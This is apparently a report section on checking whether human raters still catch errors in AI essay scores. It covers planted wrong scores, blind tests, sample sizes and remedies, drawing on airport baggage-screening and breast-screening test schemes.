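The idea of testing inspectors with false targets is older than airport security. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to earlier suggestions about radar monitors and industrial inspectors, which the psychologist Donald Broadbent mentioned in 1964.

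The airport version, threat image projection (TIP), adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025) that airports do this to 1% to 4% of bags. If a screener suspects an item, she presses a button and immediately learns whether the software put it there. If it did, she inspects the bag again without the false item. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their performance.

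The researchers analysed almost 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The screeners knew that TIP was monitoring them. The researchers compared the TIP results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through security, to see whether TIP predicted real performance. Screeners found 79% of these items. A screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which corresponds to finding about 85% of the items instead of 79%.

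TIP therefore helps distinguish stronger screeners from weaker ones, but it overstates how many real threats they would find. Hit rates were higher on the false threats than in the covert tests, perhaps because some projected images are too easy to spot. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images could make the method less effective.

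The average TIP hit rate also rose over the four years, even though the airport said it replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images, and it is not possible to tell which from the data.

### Test sets for breast-screening readers

PERFORMS is a testing scheme for people who read breast X-rays in the UK. Chen, James and colleagues (2023) report in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* that readers must take part in external testing, and that PERFORMS offers a set of 60 cases twice a year. Readers get feedback on each case when they finish the set. Once everyone has taken part, PERFORMS also sends each reader an anonymous comparison with the others.

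The scheme flags readers whose results are far below the rest and notifies them and a regional quality office. This may lead to a review of their practice or further training, but a poor result does not automatically stop someone from reading. *Breast screening* (2024), the NHS guidance for readers in England, requires an annual comparison of test results with real screening data. It says that a few readers may need retraining, for example on secondment to an accredited centre.

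*The relationship between mammography readers real-life performance and performance in a test-set* examines whether test results predict real performance, using data on 452 readers between 2013 and 2016. The correlation between test and real results was 0.18 for cancer detection, 0.15 for the share of women recalled for further examination, and highest, at 0.26, for the share of recalled women who had cancer. Even a correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation between readers, though the researchers call these correlations strong.

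Luck in the real screening results probably explains part of this weakness, because no test can predict which readers will happen to see more women with cancer. A reader who read the minimum of 4,500 cases as first reader over the three years would expect to find about 35 cancers. At that number, chance alone would give detection rates a standard deviation of about 1.3 per 1,000 women. The actual figure across all readers was 1.55.

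The 56 readers whom PERFORMS had flagged at least once found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, while the other 396 found 7.9. Individual results in the two groups overlapped widely, so a flag is a good reason to examine a reader's work but not proof of poor performance.

The scheme can also identify readers who have not yet acquired the skill. *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers* (Chen, 2016) reports that, on one set, 59 new readers found 72% of the cancers and 726 experienced readers found 86%.

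However, readers know that no patient depends on their test answers, and typically about 35% of the test cases are cancers, compared with fewer than 1% in real screening. They may therefore recall cases more or less readily than they do at work. Seeds in a live queue largely avoid this problem because examiners don't know which answers are tests.

### How to plant a wrong AI score

A board should start with essays that several experts have scored without seeing the AI's scores. It can then plant wrong AI scores on some of these essays, leave correct AI scores on others, and mix them all into the ordinary queue. The essays with correct AI scores measure the false correction rate. Without them, the board could not detect a rater who caught every planted error by changing every score. The airport's TIP system had this weakness because it supplied no usable false alarm rate.

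The board should measure the size of each planted error from the reference score. In the EduPanel study, Dong and colleagues instead moved each score at least two points from the AI's original score. If the AI had given 5 to something that deserved 3, lowering the score by two points would have corrected it. They also dropped cases where the experts' consensus was unclear. The board should do the same before the test begins, because it would be unfair to mark a rater wrong on a case that experts cannot settle.

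Some planted scores should be too harsh and others too generous, and the errors should resemble the AI's real mistakes, such as middling marks for excellent or weak essays. The board should include some small errors, since the EduPanel experts missed these more often than large ones, but none smaller than the usual difference between two good raters. A few rare and serious errors, such as a zero for a sound essay, are also worth including.

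If the software displays an explanation with its score, the explanation for a planted error must support the wrong score. Otherwise, a rater can spot the contradiction without judging the essay, as when a proposed score of 2 appears beside a paragraph praising the argument.

Planted errors should also be rare. If the AI gets 8% of scores wrong, planting errors in another 2% changes the rater's experience only slightly. But if the AI gets 0.5% wrong, about four in five of the errors she meets will be planted, and she may become more watchful than usual. Airports want this effect, because people tend to miss rare threats. A board that wants to measure ordinary behaviour could plant errors at 1% for some raters and 3% for others, to see whether the rate affects the share they catch.

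The board must remove every planted score before it releases results. The safest way is to plant scores only on essays whose final marks it has already stored, as the exam boards do, so that the rater can't change those marks. The board must also exclude planted scores from the override rate and from any data used to retrain the AI.

### How to test unaided scoring

An unaided test is harder to disguise when raters normally see AI scores, because the missing score reveals it. The board can hide the tests by also sending raters some ordinary essays without AI scores. Suppose a rater scores 200 essays a week and 20 arrive without an AI score. If ten of these have reference scores, tests make up 5% of her essays, the usual seeding rate in England, and she cannot tell which ten they are. The other ten need scoring anyway, and all 20 give her practice at scoring unaided.

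The test essays should cover the whole scale. Rhead and colleagues point out that if the test essays for a ten-mark question run only from 3 to 7, the results apply only to that range. They would not reveal that a rater had begun to bunch her marks in the middle, as many AI models do.

The two tests are easier to compare when they use the same essays. For each essay, the board randomly assigns half the raters to see a planted error and half to score blind. Suppose 80% of the blind scores match the reference, but only 45% of the raters who see the wrong AI score change it to the reference score. Because the essays are identical and the raters comparable, the 35-point difference is due to showing the wrong score, apart from chance.

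### Gaming, fairness and contaminated reference scores

Raters can learn the correct marks for test essays, or seeds, if these are reused. Rhead and colleagues note that examiners may receive feedback on a seed, including its mark, and use it if the seed reappears. In some systems, examiners who helped to set the definitive marks may later be tested on the same seeds. A board should retire seeds after a limited number of uses and never test raters on seeds whose definitive marks they helped to set.

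Immediate feedback teaches raters quickly, but it can mislead them about work that isn't a test. A screener who presses the button and learns there is no false threat may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Similarly, a rater who changes an AI score and gets no message about a planted error could take the silence to mean the AI was right. Sending feedback at the end of the week would avoid this.

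Rhead and colleagues warn that boards could also improve their own figures by removing useful test essays (seeds) with high failure rates, which would weaken the monitoring. Managers whose results depend on the seeds should therefore not decide which ones to drop.

Raters should know in advance that they may be tested and what a poor result can lead to. This is fairer than secrecy, and judging by the airport data, a test can still predict performance when people know about it. Raters should also be able to challenge a reference score, especially if most of those who scored the essay blind gave a different score.

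Reference scores can be biased towards the AI even when an expert sets them. In the EduPanel study, the AI's average error was 0.55 points against the main reference scores, which drew on the AI's comments, but 0.85 against a consensus of the experts' blind scores. Part of that gap may reflect real mistakes that only the AI detected. But if a board tests raters against reference scores influenced by the AI, those who follow the AI will tend to look more accurate than they are. The board should therefore set its reference scores before anyone involved sees the AI's.

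### How many tests are enough

Suppose a board wants to know whether its raters' catch rate has fallen from 60% to 45%. The number of planted errors it needs in each period is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and p̄ is their average, 0.525. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. This gives (1.384 + 0.586)² / 0.0225, or about 173 planted errors in each period.

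A rater who verifies 200 scores a week sees four planted errors a week if 2% of the scores contain one. She would need about 43 weeks to see 173, and the board would have to wait as long again for the second period. Thirty such raters together see 120 a week and reach 173 in less than two weeks.

Pooling results across raters can reveal a fall in the detection rate that individual results would miss. If each rater sees 20 planted errors in each period, the measured change in one rater's detection rate has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points, so a real fall of 15 points could easily go unnoticed. For all 30 raters together, with 600 errors in each period, the margin is about 6 points.

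The figure of 173 is right only if the results are independent, but some raters are consistently more watchful than others. If each rater contributes ten results and differences between raters account for 5% of the variation, the board should multiply 173 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.45, which gives about 251. Testing the same raters in both periods offsets some of this increase, because stable differences between them cancel out.

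An average can also hide a sharp decline in one rater's performance. If one of the 30 raters stopped catching any errors, the pooled rate would fall only from 60% to 58%. The board should therefore look at individual results too, but if a rater does poorly, it should test that rater more before imposing any penalty.

Researchers studying airport security screeners have dealt with the same problem. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), Hofer and Schwaninger recommended combining data before judging individual screeners. Buser and colleagues later estimated how much data is needed to reach different levels of reliability. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's results that reflects real differences between them. They accept a reliability of 0.7 for comparing groups but recommend at least 0.8 for decisions such as compulsory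 retraining. On average, a reliability of 0.7 required 125 false threats per screener, 0.8 required 214 and 0.9 required 481.

These numbers may not carry over to raters, because they depend on how much the people being tested differ from one another. As more screeners approached a perfect hit rate, the number of false threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. At four planted errors a week, a rater would need about a year to see 214. Planted errors are therefore a poor basis for penalising a rater, at least until she has seen a great many of them.

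Unaided tests produce enough data sooner. By the same formula, detecting a fall in unaided accuracy from 80% to 70% takes about 293 essays in each period. Thirty raters can supply that number in a week if each scores ten test essays.

### What a falling override rate means

When raters change fewer AI scores than before, the two tests together help to explain why.

| Catch rate on planted errors | Unaided accuracy | Most likely explanation | What to check next |
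|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | The AI makes fewer errors | Blind scores for a random sample of essays |
| Lower | Steady | Raters defer to the AI or read less carefully | False correction rate and time spent on each essay |
| Lower | Lower | Raters have lost skill | Raters who do not use the AI, and a retest after a refresher |
| Steady | Lower | The planted errors are too easy or familiar, or the unaided test has become harder | New essays for both tests |

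A better AI can also lower the catch rate, because raters may want more evidence before they object to a score when errors are rare. A lower false correction rate would support this explanation. If raters catch fewer errors but wrongly change as many correct scores as before, they are more likely to be skimming.

When both measures fall, the board can rule out other causes, such as harder test essays, only by comparing these raters with a group that has not used the AI. It has to set up this group before introducing the AI, ideally by choosing members at random, because it can't create one after everybody has spent a year checking AI scores.

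### Matching the response to the cause

If the AI has improved and the raters have not changed, the raters need no correction. The other results call for different responses, and researchers have tested few of those responses on examiners.

| Response | When to use it | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the workflow so that raters score first, or score separately from the AI | Deference | Yes, in medicine and other fields, but not with examiners over a season |
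| Retrain raters with reference essays and feedback | Lost skill | Partly, among breast-screening readers, but not for skill lost through using AI |
| Require regular blind scoring | Early signs of lost skill, or prevention | In use for monitoring, but apparently not tested as a way to preserve skill |
| Suspend a rater's sign-off | Unaided accuracy below the qualifying standard | Established practice with seeded scripts, but apparently not compared with milder responses |

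Retraining is a poor remedy for raters who defer to the AI, because they can already score the essays. They are more likely to benefit from recording a score before they see the AI's, or from an hourly target that leaves them time to read. The board can then repeat the planted-error test to see whether the change has worked.

Exam boards can reuse their existing training for raters who have lost skill. Ofqual's *Online standardisation* describes how examiners practise on answers where they can see the definitive mark and the reasons for it, and then mark a qualifying set. These raters could repeat both stages without AI scores.

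Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that targeted practice can change behaviour. In 2021, PERFORMS offered an optional set of cases designed to reduce unnecessary recalls. The 317 readers who took this set and the regular tests before and after it had a significantly lower recall rate afterwards. However, this was a before-and-after comparison among volunteers, and fewer recalls are an improvement only if readers still find the cancers.

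*Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers around the year when they first took part in test-set training. Those who found more of the cancers in the test tended to improve more in real screening, with a correlation of 0.69. But readers who wrongly recalled more healthy women in the test also tended to improve more. Some of the gain may have come from being more willing to recall women rather than from better judgement.

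Regular blind scoring has a rough precedent in the NHS, which requires readers to report at least 5,000 cases a year, including at least 1,500 as first reader. The first reader works without a colleague's opinion, while the second reader in many centres can see the first reader's. Nobody knows the right minimum for essays, and if the Polish colonoscopy study is a guide, practice alone may not be enough.

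When a rater's sign-off is suspended, her approval doesn't count until she passes another blind test. She can keep scoring essays for practice. The board also has to decide what to do about the scores she has approved since her last good result. After reviewing an examiner's marking, WJEC can let the marks stand, adjust them or have a senior examiner mark the scripts again. Adjustment can correct the scores of a rater who was consistently too harsh, but if her errors go in both directions, someone has to read the essays again.

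If unaided accuracy has fallen across the whole group, suspending everyone would leave the board with nobody to mark essays. The raters who kept scoring without the AI could take over the most important essays first, such as those near a pass mark.
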